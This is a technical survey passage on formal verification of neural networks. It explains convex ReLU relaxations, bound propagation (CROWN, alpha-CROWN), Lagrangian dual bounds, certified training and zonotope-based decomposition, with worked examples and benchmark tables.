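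The task in the main experiment was to adjust the measured features of undrinkable water samples, within limits, so that a classifier would label as many as possible drinkable. The decomposition's solutions were about as good as those from the exact encoding wherever the exact encoding finished. With 100 samples, the decomposition handled the 64-layer network in under 90 seconds, while the exact encoding failed on anything deeper than six layers of 128 neurons. On a tree-planting problem, the exact encoding took 111 to 860 seconds and the decomposition took 0.4 to 6.5 seconds. The decomposition did not always converge. Only 40% of the runs with the smallest network, which had two layers of 16 neurons, reached agreement within 50 rounds, though all runs with at least 16 layers of 128 neurons did.

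This speed does not carry over to proofs of safety. In a typical verification problem the input is continuous, so the only integer variables come from the encoding of the network. Without them, the method reduces to a gradient search over the network's inputs, which can find counterexamples but cannot rule them out. For any fixed λ, the global minimum of the combined objective over x and u is a lower bound on the true minimum, because the added terms vanish when u = x. But the alternating steps may not find that global minimum, and a higher value is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

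## Convex relaxations of each neuron

Integer encodings keep the feasible set exact, but the solver may have to split it into very many cases. The second primal strategy computes a lower bound on the exact minimum instead. It replaces the graph of each unstable ReLU with a convex region that contains the graph, which makes the whole feasible set convex, and then minimises over this larger set.

This bound is sound because the larger set still contains every run of the real network, including the one with the worst margin.

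A positive bound proves the property, but a negative bound alone leaves the result unknown. For example, under the triangle relaxation on [−1, 1], the running example has a relaxed minimum of −1/4 although its property is true, while the margin x + 2 − 4 ReLU(x) has a relaxed minimum of −1 and its property is false.

### From a box to a triangle

For an unstable neuron with pre-activation z, activation a and pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u, the crudest convex region is the box 0 ≤ a ≤ u, which interval arithmetic uses. To bound the next layer's pre-activations from below, interval arithmetic uses the lower bound of each activation with a positive weight and the upper bound of each activation with a negative weight. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On the running example it gives −7/4, as computed earlier.

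A tighter kind of region lies between two sloping lines:

```
α·z  ≤  a  ≤  u(z − l)/(u − l),      with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1
```

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1, because αz is then at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive.

Verifiers differ in how they choose α. Fast-Lin and DeepZ, two methods from 2018, give the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l), so the region is a parallelogram. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) let the two slopes differ. A common rule is to minimise the area between the lines, which is

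```
area  =  (u − l)/2 · (u − α(u + l))
```

The area of the relaxation is smallest at α = 1 if u is larger than −l, and at α = 0 if u is smaller than −l. For l = −1 and u = 3, the parallelogram has an area of 3, while the relaxation with α = 1 has an area of 2. According to Salman and colleagues, Fast-Lin and DeepZ produce numerically identical bounds, as do CROWN and DeepPoly, which verify more than the first two.

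The triangle relaxation keeps both extreme lower lines, with slopes 0 and 1, instead of choosing one line:

```
a ≥ 0,      a ≥ z,      a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
```

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) used these three inequalities to approximate the whole network's behaviour for a solver. The solver tried assignments of neurons to on or off, and a linear program over the triangles could often show that a partial assignment was impossible. For l = −1 and u = 3, the triangle's area is 1.5, half that of the parallelogram.

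The triangle lies inside all the other regions, but the others are not all nested in one another. At z = l, the lower line of the parallelogram allows a = αl, a negative output that no ReLU can produce and that the box excludes. For example, if the margin is ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the box gives the exact minimum of 0, while the parallelogram gives −1/2.

### Why no smaller convex region exists

The *convex hull* of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between l and u, so no convex relaxation of a single ReLU over these bounds can be tighter.

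To prove this, note that the graph consists of two line segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from there to (u, u). Its convex hull is therefore the set of all weighted averages of these three corners, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose that (z, a) is such an average. Only the corner (u, u) has a height other than zero, so its weight must be a/u. The horizontal coordinate then determines the weight of (l, 0), and the third weight is whatever remains:

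```
weight of (u, u):    a/u
weight of (l, 0):    (a − z)/(−l)
weight of (0, 0):    1 − a/u − (a − z)/(−l)
```

The point is in the convex hull exactly when all three weights are non-negative. The first weight is non-negative when a ≥ 0, and the second when a ≥ z. Multiplying the third by −lu, which is positive, gives the condition a(u − l) ≤ u(z − l), whose boundary is the upper side of the triangle. The three inequalities therefore describe the convex hull exactly.

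Salman and colleagues prove more generally that, for any bounded activation function, the convex hull of its graph lies between the greatest convex function below the graph and the smallest concave function above it. They also show that imposing each neuron's triangle separately gives the convex hull of a whole ReLU layer if the pre-activations can take every combination of values within their bounds. In a real network, the pre-activations usually cannot, because they depend on the same inputs.

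### Bound propagation

With the triangle relaxation, the verification problem is a linear program that contains every neuron of the network. With only one lower and one upper line per neuron, a much simpler procedure can find a lower bound. This procedure is *bound propagation*, which some papers call back-substitution. It starts from the margin, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer's activations, and works backwards:

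1. Replace each unstable activation by one of its lines. If its coefficient is positive, use the lower line, since a smaller activation gives a smaller margin. If the coefficient is negative, use the upper line. Stable neurons need no approximation, because their activation is either z or 0.
2. The result is a linear function of the layer's pre-activations. Substitute zₖ = Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ to express it in the activations of the layer before, and collect the coefficients.
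3. Repeat both steps until only the input remains. The margin is then at least vᵀx + e for every x in X, for some vector v and number e.
4. Minimise this linear function over X.

The last step needs no solver if X is a box. Each input goes to its lower end if its coefficient is positive and to its upper end if it is negative. For a box that allows each input to move by up to ε from a centre x̂, the minimum is

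```
vᵀx̂ + e − ε·(|v₁| + |v₂| + …)
```

For a Euclidean ball of radius ε, the sum of absolute values becomes the length of v.

The bound is sound because each replacement can only lower the function and each substitution leaves it unchanged. The procedure must recheck the signs of the coefficients at every layer, since the coefficients are products of many weights. Kern and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, the procedure gives the same bound as a linear-programming solver on the problem with two lines per neuron.

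In the running example, the margin is a₁ − a₂ − x + 1/4, and both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1. The coefficient of a₁ is positive, so a₁ becomes αx. The coefficient of a₂ is negative, so a₂ becomes (1 − x)/2, its upper line with z₂ = −x. This gives

```
g(x)  ≥  αx − (1 − x)/2 − x + 1/4  =  (α − 1/2)x − 1/4
```

and the minimum over [−1, 1] is −1/4 − |α − 1/2|. A slope of 0 or 1 gives −3/4, while a slope of 1/2 gives −1/4.

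Fast-Lin's equal slopes are thus the best choice here, even though CROWN usually does better. The area rule cannot distinguish between the slopes. Since u + l = 0, every slope leaves the same area between the lines, yet the resulting bounds differ by up to 1/2. A line that fits one neuron well may still give a poor bound on the margin.

### Pre-activation bounds come first

The lines depend on l and u, so a verifier needs pre-activation bounds for a neuron before it can relax that neuron. It computes these bounds layer by layer. The first layer's pre-activations are linear functions of the input, so the verifier can compute their exact ranges over a box directly. These ranges determine the lines for the first layer. The verifier then treats each second-layer pre-activation as the output of a shorter network, bounds it from below and above, and moves on to the third layer.

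For example, the two-neuron network from earlier computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(1 − a) for x between −1 and 1/2. The first neuron has l = −1 and u = 1/2, so its upper line is a ≤ (x + 1)/3. The second neuron's pre-activation, 1 − a, is therefore at least 1 − (x + 1)/3, which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The lower line a ≥ 0 means the pre-activation is at most 1. Since the pre-activation is always positive, the second neuron is always on and needs no relaxation. This means b = 1 − a, so the relaxation's minimum for b is 1/2, which is also the exact minimum.

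If the bounds for earlier layers are valid, the relaxed constraints allow every real run of the network, so the bounds for the next layer are valid too. Looseness in the bounds also carries over from each layer to the next.

Computing the pre-activation bounds takes up most of the computation. Finding the best possible bounds for a triangle relaxation requires solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron, and networks can have millions of neurons. Salman and colleagues solved such programs on a cluster with 1,000 CPU nodes, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years, even though the networks were small classifiers of digits and small photographs. Bound propagation replaces each linear program with a backward pass of matrix multiplications, and a graphics processor can handle all the neurons in a layer together. Each layer needs its own pass back to the input, so the number of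 layer steps grows with the square of the depth.

### Optimising the slopes

CROWN and DeepPoly have no adjustable slopes, so more running time cannot improve their bounds, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) notes. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) removed this limitation by treating the slope of every unstable neuron's lower line as a variable. This method is now known as α-CROWN, and the competition winner α,β-CROWN uses it to compute bounds.

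The method searches for the slopes that give the highest lower bound. It starts from slopes set by a fixed rule, runs bound propagation, and uses automatic differentiation (the standard technique for training networks) to find how the bound changes with each slope. It then adjusts each slope slightly to raise the bound, brings any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1 back into it, and repeats.

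In the running example, the linear function is (α − 1/2)x − 1/4, and its derivative with respect to α is x. If α starts at 0, the function is −x/2 − 1/4, which is lowest at x = 1. The derivative there is 1, so the method increases α. With steps of 0.1, the bound rises from −0.75 to −0.65, then −0.55, and reaches −0.25 after five steps, when α = 1/2. Beyond α = 1/2, the lowest point moves to x = −1 and the derivative becomes −1, so the method would reverse any further step.

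Each choice of slopes gives a valid lower bound. The search over slopes can therefore stop at any time, even at a local optimum, without losing soundness, unlike a search over inputs.

For fixed pre-activation bounds, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program with full triangles. The constraint a ≥ αz is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower constraints, with weight α on a ≥ z and 1 − α on a ≥ 0. The slopes correspond to the multipliers in a Lagrangian dual. Xu and colleagues report that optimising the slopes can be ten to a hundred times as fast as solving the linear program.

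The optimised bound can even be higher than that of the linear program, because better slopes also improve the pre-activation bounds, which a linear program has to treat as constants. For example, suppose a small network has input x in [−1, 1], with a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(1/2 − a) and margin 1 − b. The true minimum margin is 1/2.

- With α = 1 for the first neuron, the second pre-activation seems to reach 1/2 − (−1) = 3/2. The upper line for b is then ¾(1 − a), and bound propagation gives −1/2.
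- A linear program built on the same pre-activation bounds can use a ≥ 0 as well as a ≥ x, which raises the bound to 1/4.
- Lowering α to 0 reduces the second neuron's upper bound to its true value of 1/2. The upper line becomes ½(1 − a), and bound propagation gives exactly 1/2.

(Interval arithmetic is also exact on this network.) Xu and colleagues observed the same pattern on a larger problem. CROWN's initial bound was much lower than the linear program's, but optimising the slopes soon raised it above the linear program's. A new linear program with the improved pre-activation bounds gave a slightly tighter bound still, which suggests that most of the gain had come from those pre-activation bounds.

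### What separate relaxation loses

On the running example, the full triangle relaxation gives no better bound than the best pair of lines. Its minimum is −1/4, the same value found in the last section, and occurs at x = 0 with a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1/2.

| Relaxation | Lower bound | Gap to the true minimum of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −7/4 | 2 |
| Two lines, lower slope 0 or 1 | −3/4 | 1 |
| Two lines, lower slope 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
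| Full triangle | −1/4 | 1/2 |

The remaining gap arises because the two neurons share one input but the verifier relaxes them separately. In the real network, z₂ = −z₁, so the two pre-activations lie on a diagonal of the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], where a₁ − a₂ equals x exactly. But the triangles and lines are built from separate intervals for z₁ and z₂, so they have to be valid on the whole square.

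This alone forces a loss of 1/2. Any linear function of z₁ and z₂ that stays below a₁ − a₂ on the square has a value at (0, 0) equal to the average of its values at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Since a₁ − a₂ is −1 at (0, 1) and 0 at (0, −1), the linear function is at most −1/2 at (0, 0). The input x = 0 produces (0, 0), where a₁ − a₂ is 0. Therefore, no choice of lines can give a bound above −1/2 + 1/4 = −1/4, even though no input produces (0, 1) or (0, −1).

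Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, call this geometric loss, meaning the error from enclosing the set of possible pre-activations in a larger, simpler set. They note that it can be severe when the input set is a Euclidean ball. The smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far in 3,072 dimensions. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, likewise say that single-neuron methods are imprecise because they ignore the dependence between neurons. The size of this imprecision on trained networks, and how much of it joint relaxations remove, are separate questions.

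### Using the property to tighten the bounds

A verifier can sometimes prove a property with triangles alone, even when the first relaxation fails. Ehlers proposed adding the condition for a violation to the linear program before computing the pre-activation bounds. The resulting bounds only need to hold for possible counterexamples, not for every allowed input. If no point satisfies all the constraints, there is no counterexample.

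This works on the running example. The last section showed that the relaxed margin at x is at least |x|/2 − 1/4. A violation requires a margin of zero or less, so any counterexample must lie between −1/2 and 1/2. With pre-activation bounds of −1/2 and 1/2, the new triangles give a relaxed margin of at least |x|/2, so only x = 0 could be a counterexample. At that point both pre-activations are exactly zero, so the neurons need no relaxation and the margin is 1/4. This is positive, so x = 0 is not a counterexample and the property holds.

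The method needed only three rounds because the margin is fairly large. If the constant in the running example were 1/1000 instead of 1/4, each round would shorten the interval by 1/500 on each side, so the proof would take about 500 rounds. In a large network, every round also requires solving two linear programs for each neuron.

### Other activation functions

Bound propagation works with any activation function for which a verifier can find a valid lower and upper line. For the sigmoid, *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses chords and tangents. If the curve is convex over the input interval, the chord between its endpoints is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one. If it is concave, the reverse holds. If the interval includes both convex and concave parts, the chord may cross the curve, and the verifier has to find other lines.

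Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, has linear bounds too. If d is the maximum of c₁, …, cₘ and each cᵢ is at least lᵢ, Ehlers uses d ≥ cᵢ for every i, together with

```
d  ≤  (c₁ + … + cₘ) − (l₁ + … + lₘ) + max(l₁, …, lₘ)
```

These are the tightest possible linear constraints only if the inputs have no upper bounds, though Ehlers calls them the tightest without this condition. For two inputs between 0 and 1, the constraints allow d = 2 when both inputs are 1. Salman and colleagues note that the relaxation is not optimal.

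Designing adjustable lines by hand for each new activation function takes considerable effort. Kern and colleagues automate it in a method called SLiR. For an activation function f and any slope m, they compute the smallest shift that places the line above the graph:

```
b(m)  =  maximum of f(z) − m·z over l ≤ z ≤ u
```

The line mz + b(m) is then a valid upper bound for any slope m, and replacing the maximum with a minimum gives a lower bound. For ReLU on [−1, 1] with m = 1/2, the two shifts are 1/2 and 0, which gives the same parallelogram as before. If the maximum has no convenient formula, SLiR first encloses f between two piecewise-linear functions and computes the shifts from those. It builds this enclosure only once, so each step of the slope optimisation still takes little computation.

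The largest improvement was on a digit classifier with the LiSHT activation function, z·tanh(z). With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, SLiR proved robustness for 86 of 100 images, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. An attack had found no counterexample for 95 of the 100, so at most nine more could be robust. For GELU, the number proved robust rose only from 73 to 75. On a LiSHT network for small colour photographs, no method proved any image robust, although the attack had failed on 56 of the 100.

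## Lagrangian duals and the bounds they give

Many solvers return a valid bound for the triangle relaxation's linear program only when they have finished. Dual methods remove the equations that link the layers and add their violations, weighted by multipliers, to the objective. The resulting problem splits into many small ones, and any values of the multipliers give a valid lower bound, even before the method has finished.

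### Prices on broken constraints

Suppose we want to minimise f(v) over all v in a simple set S, subject to a difficult constraint h(v) = 0. Drop the constraint and add a charge for violating it:

```
D(μ)  =  minimum over v in S of   f(v) + μ·h(v)
```

The number μ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which sets the penalty per unit of h(v). If μ = 3, a point with h(v) = 0.1 receives a penalty of 0.3, and a point with h(v) = −0.1 receives a reward of 0.3. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier.

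For any prices, D(μ) is at most the true minimum p*. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let v* be the solution of the original problem. It lies in S and has h(v*) = 0, so it pays nothing.
2. D(μ) is a minimum over a set that contains v*, so D(μ) ≤ f(v*) + μ·0 = p*.

This fact is *weak duality*. The proof doesn't use convexity, so it applies to the original verification problem with its exact ReLUs. It also covers constraints of the form h(v) ≤ 0, as long as their multipliers are nonnegative, because at a feasible point each multiplier times its constraint value is then zero or less.

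The *Lagrangian dual* is the problem of maximising D(μ) over the multipliers μ. For a fixed v, f(v) + μ·h(v) is an affine function of μ, and D(μ) is the minimum of these functions over all v. A minimum of affine functions is concave, so every local maximum of D is global, however irregular f and h are. A verifier can also stop the search at any time and keep the best bound found so far.

Computing D(μ) still requires a global minimum over S, so a dual method is practical only if this inner problem is easy to solve, or at least easy to bound from below. Even the best multipliers μ may leave D(μ) below p*, and the difference is the duality gap. If the gap is zero, *strong duality* holds.

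### Pricing the layer equations

Dvijotham and colleagues applied this to the exact verification problem in 2018. They priced every equation in the network and kept only the input set and an interval for each neuron. Write the margin as wᵀxₙ₋₁ + e, where w and e combine the last layer with the property. With their signs changed to suit a minimisation, the inner problem is to minimise

```
wᵀσ(zₙ₋₁) + e
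   +  sum over k = 1, …, n−1 of   μₖᵀ(zₖ − Wₖxₖ₋₁ − bₖ)
   +  sum over k = 1, …, n−2 of   λₖᵀ(xₖ − σ(zₖ))
```

where μₖ holds the prices of the affine equations and λₖ the prices of the activation equations. The last hidden layer needs no λ because its activation function already appears in the objective.

No remaining constraint links one variable to another, except perhaps within the input set. Collecting the terms for each variable therefore gives separate problems:

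- The input x₀ has the linear objective −(W₁ᵀμ₁)ᵀx₀. On a box, each input goes to one of its ends.
- Each activation in layers 1 to n−2 is multiplied by its component of λₖ − Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁. It goes to the lower end of its interval if this coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative.
- Each pre-activation minimises μz − λσ(z) between its bounds l and u. (In the last hidden layer, −w takes the place of λ.)

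Only the third problem involves the activation function, and it has a single variable. For an unstable ReLU, the objective consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero, so the optimum is at l, 0 or u. For the sigmoid, the optimum is at one of the two ends or at a point where the objective's derivative is zero. There are at most two such points, and they satisfy σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = μ/λ. The method therefore doesn't need linear bounds on the activation function.

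The input set doesn't have to be convex, because the dual only requires minimising linear functions over it. For example, suppose an attacker may change at most k pixels, each by up to ε. The attacker reaches the minimum by changing the k pixels with the largest absolute coefficients, each by ε in the direction that decreases the function.

To improve the multipliers, the verifier uses the amount by which the inner solution violates each equation, zₖ − Wₖxₖ₋₁ − bₖ. This violation is the slope of D with respect to the multiplier, so if it is positive for some neuron, a small increase in that neuron's multiplier raises the bound, and if it is negative, a small decrease does. Where several inner solutions tie, D has a kink and each solution gives a different slope, called a supergradient. Each step adds the violations, scaled by a small step size, to their multipliers. This requires the same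 matrix products as running the network and backpropagation.

### The running example

The running example has one hidden layer, so the only equations to price are z₁ = x and z₂ = −x. This gives

```
D(μ₁, μ₂)  =   min of  ReLU(z₁) + μ₁z₁
             + min of −ReLU(z₂) + μ₂z₂
             + min of (μ₂ − μ₁ − 1)x
             + 1/4
```

where each variable ranges over [−1, 1]. If both prices are zero, the three minima are 0, −1 and −1, and the bound is −7/4. This is the same as the result of interval arithmetic.

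One inner solution at these prices is z₁ = 0, z₂ = 1 and x = 1. It violates the first equation by z₁ − x = −1 and the second by z₂ + x = 2. A step of size 1/4 changes the prices to −1/4 and 1/2, and the bound rises to −1/2. Now z₂ = −1 and z₂ = 1 tie. Choosing −1, together with z₁ = 0 and x = 1, gives violations of −1 and 0, and the next step reaches the prices −1/2 and 1/2. At these prices the three terms are

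```
ReLU(z₁) − z₁/2   =   |z₁|/2       minimum  0
−ReLU(z₂) + z₂/2  =  −|z₂|/2       minimum −1/2
0·x                                minimum  0
```

and the bound is −1/2 + 1/4 = −1/4, the same as from the triangle program. If the method had chosen z₂ = 1 at the tie, the second price would have overshot to 1 and the bound would have fallen to −5/4. Supergradient steps can make the bound worse, so implementations usually reduce the step size over time.

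No other multipliers give a better bound. For any multipliers, the first minimum is at most 0, the value at z₁ = 0, and the third is at most 0, the value at x = 0. The second is at most the average of the values at z₂ = 1 and z₂ = −1, which is ((−1 + μ₂) + (−μ₂))/2 = −1/2. The sum therefore never exceeds −1/4. The true minimum is 1/4, so the duality gap is 1/2.

### What the first dual could verify

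Dvijotham and colleagues focused on image classifiers with smooth activation functions and allowed 300 seconds for each pair of image and wrong class. For changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, their upper bound on the share of images an attacker could get misclassified nearly matched the share that an actual attack achieved. A competing semidefinite method gave a useful bound only for the smallest network, with 20 hidden neurons.

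They also obtained what they believed were the first non-trivial bounds for CIFAR-10 classifiers, though they described the model's quality as rather poor. Other methods could already handle changes of about 26 levels on handwritten digits, but only for networks trained to optimise the verification bound itself.

Two further tests went beyond robustness for a single image. In the first, a network predicted from a software project's activity whether the project would pass 40 commits within 250 days. The dual bounded how often the prediction could switch over time if an attacker altered each input by up to 3%. In the second, an attacker divided a fixed amount of perturbation between two digit images, and the dual bounded the resulting error in the sum of the predicted digits.

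### Relaxing first gives a network run backwards

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, reversed the two steps, first replacing each unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation and then taking the dual of the resulting linear program.

A single unstable neuron shows what this dual looks like. Suppose the later layers give its activation a the coefficient v̂ in the objective. Let p and q be the prices of the lower constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, and let r be the price of the upper constraint a ≤ s(z − l), where s = u/(u − l). None of the three may be negative. The terms for this neuron are

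```
v̂·a − p·a − q(a − z) + r(a − s(z − l))
   =  (v̂ − p − q + r)·a  +  (q − r·s)·z  +  r·s·l
```

No other constraint limits a, so its coefficient must be zero; otherwise the inner minimum would be minus infinity. This gives v̂ = p + q − r. Making r positive at the same time as p or q does not improve the bound, so there are two cases. If v̂ is positive, then r = 0 and p + q = v̂. Setting q = αv̂, with α between 0 and 1, makes the coefficient of z equal to αv̂. If v̂ is negative, then p = q = 0 and r = −v̂, so the coefficient of z is s·v̂.

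Together with the stable neurons, this gives a rule for the coefficient v that each neuron passes back from its activation to its pre-activation:

```
v  =  v̂                  if the neuron is always on
      0                  if it is always off
      α·v̂                if it is unstable and v̂ ≥ 0
      u/(u − l) · v̂      if it is unstable and v̂ < 0
```

Multiplying by the transposed weight matrix then gives the coefficients v̂ for the previous layer. The dual is thus a network that runs from the margin back to the input, with its own piecewise-linear activation function. Any α between 0 and 1 gives feasible dual variables, so one backward pass produces a lower bound without a solver.

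This is the bound propagation from the last section, where α was the slope of the lower line. Salman and colleagues show that the same rule covers both Fast-Lin and CROWN. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) derives a similar backward rule from the optimality conditions of its linear program.

The coefficients v also give Lagrange multipliers μ = −v for the layer equations. In the running example, the backward pass gives z₁ the coefficient α and z₂ the coefficient −1/2, so the multipliers are −α and 1/2. At the optimal slope α = 1/2, these match the multipliers found above.

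The two duals have the same best value but lead to different optimisation problems. In the backward network, coefficients from one layer are multiplied by the slopes of the next, so the bound depends on products of slopes and is generally not concave in them. In the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, the multipliers of different layers are independent variables and the bound is concave, but there are many more variables.

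Additional linear constraints fit easily into the backward form. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) adds inequalities that involve several neurons, and the Lagrange multiplier of each inequality adds a term to the coefficients in the backward pass. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* uses multipliers for its extra inequalities in a similar way.

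### Training with the dual bound

Wong and Kolter wanted to train networks as well as verify them. They fixed every α at u/(u − l), which makes the backward pass linear, and used the resulting bound in the training objective. Training against the worst perturbation normally requires solving a hard inner problem to find that perturbation each time the weights change. The dual replaces this problem with an upper bound on the worst loss that is differentiable in the weights, so standard gradient methods can reduce the bound.

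The table gives error rates on three classification tasks, two on images and one that identifies human activities from sensor data. Attacks could change inputs by up to 0.1 in the image tasks and 0.05 in the activity task. The last column gives a proven upper bound on the error under any such attack.

| Task and training | Error without attack | Error under attack | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|
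| Handwritten digits, standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits, with dual bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Clothing images, standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Clothing images, with dual bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activities, standard | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| Human activities, with dual bound | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |

The second row matches the network for which Tjeng and colleagues later found the exact figure, 4.38%. The dual bound was off by less than 1.5 percentage points on this network, but it could not certify any images on the ordinary digit classifier. The good results therefore depend on training the network to suit the bound. This training also more than doubled the ordinary error on clothing images.

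Training the digit classifier took about five hours on one graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Most of the extra work came from computing the pre-activation bounds, which require a separate pass for each input dimension and each unstable neuron. Wong and Kolter considered this training method infeasible for full-size photographs without further approximations.

### Why the two routes give the same bound

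Dvijotham and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, the dual of the original problem is equivalent to the dual of the triangle program, even though the original problem keeps the exact ReLU. Salman and colleagues extended this result to other activation functions.

The first theorem concerns the relaxed problem, in which each activation lies between a convex lower function and a concave upper one. Strong duality holds if these functions have a finite Lipschitz constant, meaning a limit on their steepness, between the pre-activation bounds. The bound from the best Lagrange multipliers then equals the minimum of the relaxed problem.

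For ReLU, strong duality follows from the standard theory of linear programs, but curved relaxations need a separate argument. The usual argument relies on Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, and such a point may not exist. For instance, suppose a neuron's pre-activation is always −1 but its proved bounds are −1 and 1. The upper and lower sides of the triangle meet at −1, so the activation must be exactly 0 and cannot satisfy both inequalities strictly.

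Salman and colleagues instead asked how far the minimum can fall if every constraint is loosened slightly. If each layer's steepness is bounded, a small error in one layer causes at most a proportionate error in the next, so the minimum falls by at most a constant times the loosening. The optimal Lagrange multipliers measure the rate of this fall, so finite multipliers are enough to close the duality gap.

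Their second theorem states that the dual of the original non-convex problem has the same optimal value as the dual of the tightest neuron-by-neuron relaxation. This follows from the inner problem, which for one neuron minimises the linear objective μz − λa over the graph a = σ(z). Every point in the graph's convex hull is a weighted average of points on the graph, so its objective value is the same weighted average of theirs and cannot be lower than all of them. Replacing the graph with its convex hull therefore leaves the inner minimum unchanged for all multipliers μ and λ, so the two duals are the same function.

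In the running example, with the optimal multipliers, the second neuron's term is −1/2 at both z₂ = −1 and z₂ = 1. The midpoint of these two graph points is z₂ = 0, a₂ = 1/2. The neuron cannot produce this point, but the triangle program has its minimum there. The dual minimises only over points on the graph, yet its bound is no better than if it also included this midpoint.

Together, the theorems imply that the triangle program and both duals have the same optimal value for a ReLU network with given pre-activation bounds. The second theorem assumes that no two neurons in a layer share a pre-activation. This holds for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and for max-pooling whose windows do not overlap. If the windows overlap, the inner problem has to treat several outputs together. The dual of the original problem may then be tighter than a relaxation that treats each output separately, but its inner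 problem is harder to solve.

Since the bounds are equal, a verifier can solve whichever problem is easier. Salman and colleagues recommend the dual of the original problem for activation functions such as tanh, whose convex hull has curved sides. The dual is unconstrained, its terms often have simple formulas, and the solver can stop early and still return a valid bound. The next section covers their large experiment on how far the shared bound is from the exact value.

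### Copying variables to get there faster

*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same best bound faster. Each vector of pre-activations zₖ is both the output of one affine map and the input to the next ReLU layer. The method makes a separate copy of zₖ for each use and applies Lagrange multipliers to the constraint that the copies agree. Each subproblem then contains a whole ReLU layer and the affine map after it, so the activation equations need no multipliers.

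For each neuron outside the last hidden layer, the inner problem is now to minimise μz − ω·ReLU(z), where ω is the neuron's component of Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁. As before, checking l, 0 and u is enough.

For the same μ, this bound is at least as high as that of Dvijotham and colleagues, whatever λ they use. Their dual splits the same expression into two parts and minimises each part separately:

```
min of [μz − ω·ReLU(z)]   ≥   min of [μz − λ·ReLU(z)]  +  min of [(λ − ω)x]
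```

The left-hand side requires x = ReLU(z), while the right-hand side lets x and z vary independently, which can only lower the total. The two sides are equal when λ = ω, because the last term is then zero. Decomposition therefore gives the bound for the best λ without searching for it, which leaves half as many multipliers to search over. The running example has one hidden layer and so no λ, and its bound remains −1/4.

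Bunel and colleagues improved the multipliers either by supergradient steps or by a *proximal* method, which adds a squared penalty for disagreement between the copies. The penalty makes it possible to calculate good step sizes. They compared both methods with the older dual inside a branch-and-bound verifier, which splits a problem into many subproblems and needs a bound for each. Both methods need more computation per step than the older dual, so to give all three roughly equal time, the researchers allowed 260 steps on the older dual, 160 supergradient steps on the new one, and 100 proximal steps.

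| Bounding method | Wide network: mean time | Timed out | Deep network: mean time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial solver Gurobi | 2,912 s | 50.7% | 3,007 s | 54.0% |
| Dual of Dvijotham and colleagues | 1,049 s | 20.0% | 509 s | 9.6% |
| Decomposition, supergradient | 920 s | 18.0% | 390 s | 7.2% |
| Decomposition, proximal | 891 s | 18.0% | 385 s | 6.8% |

The time limit was one hour per property. The large advantage over Gurobi is partly due to hardware, because the dual methods bounded 200 subproblems at once on a graphics processor while Gurobi solved them one by one on a single CPU. The differences between the three dual methods are real but much smaller, and they are better evidence for the decomposition because these methods used the same kind of hardware.

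### Zonotopes in place of boxes

To raise the best attainable value, a method has to let the inner problem see more than one neuron at a time. Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022), in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, kept the decomposition but changed the set over which each layer's pre-activations may range. Instead of a box they used a *zonotope*, which is the image of a box under an affine map:

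```
{ c + E·y :  every component of y lies between −1 and 1 }
```

A box is the special case in which E is diagonal. In general, several pre-activations can depend on the same component of y, so a zonotope can represent how they vary together.

In the running example, (z₁, z₂) = (x, −x), so the zonotope with c = 0 and a single column (1, −1) in E describes the pre-activations exactly. With the same multipliers as before, −1/2 and 1/2, the two neurons' terms sum to |z₁|/2 − |z₂|/2. Since |z₁| = |z₂| on the zonotope, the minimum of this sum is 0 instead of the −1/2 obtained over the box, and the bound rises to 1/4, the true minimum. The multipliers were therefore already good enough, and the whole gap came from points such as (0, 1), which are in the box but are not produced by any input.

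However, the inner problem no longer splits into a separate problem for each neuron. Jordan and colleagues prove that minimising a linear function of z and ReLU(z) over a zonotope is equivalent to verifying a two-layer network, which is NP-hard. They therefore divide the neurons of each layer into small groups and project the zonotope onto each group. This gives the box again if every group has one neuron, and the full zonotope if one group contains the whole layer.

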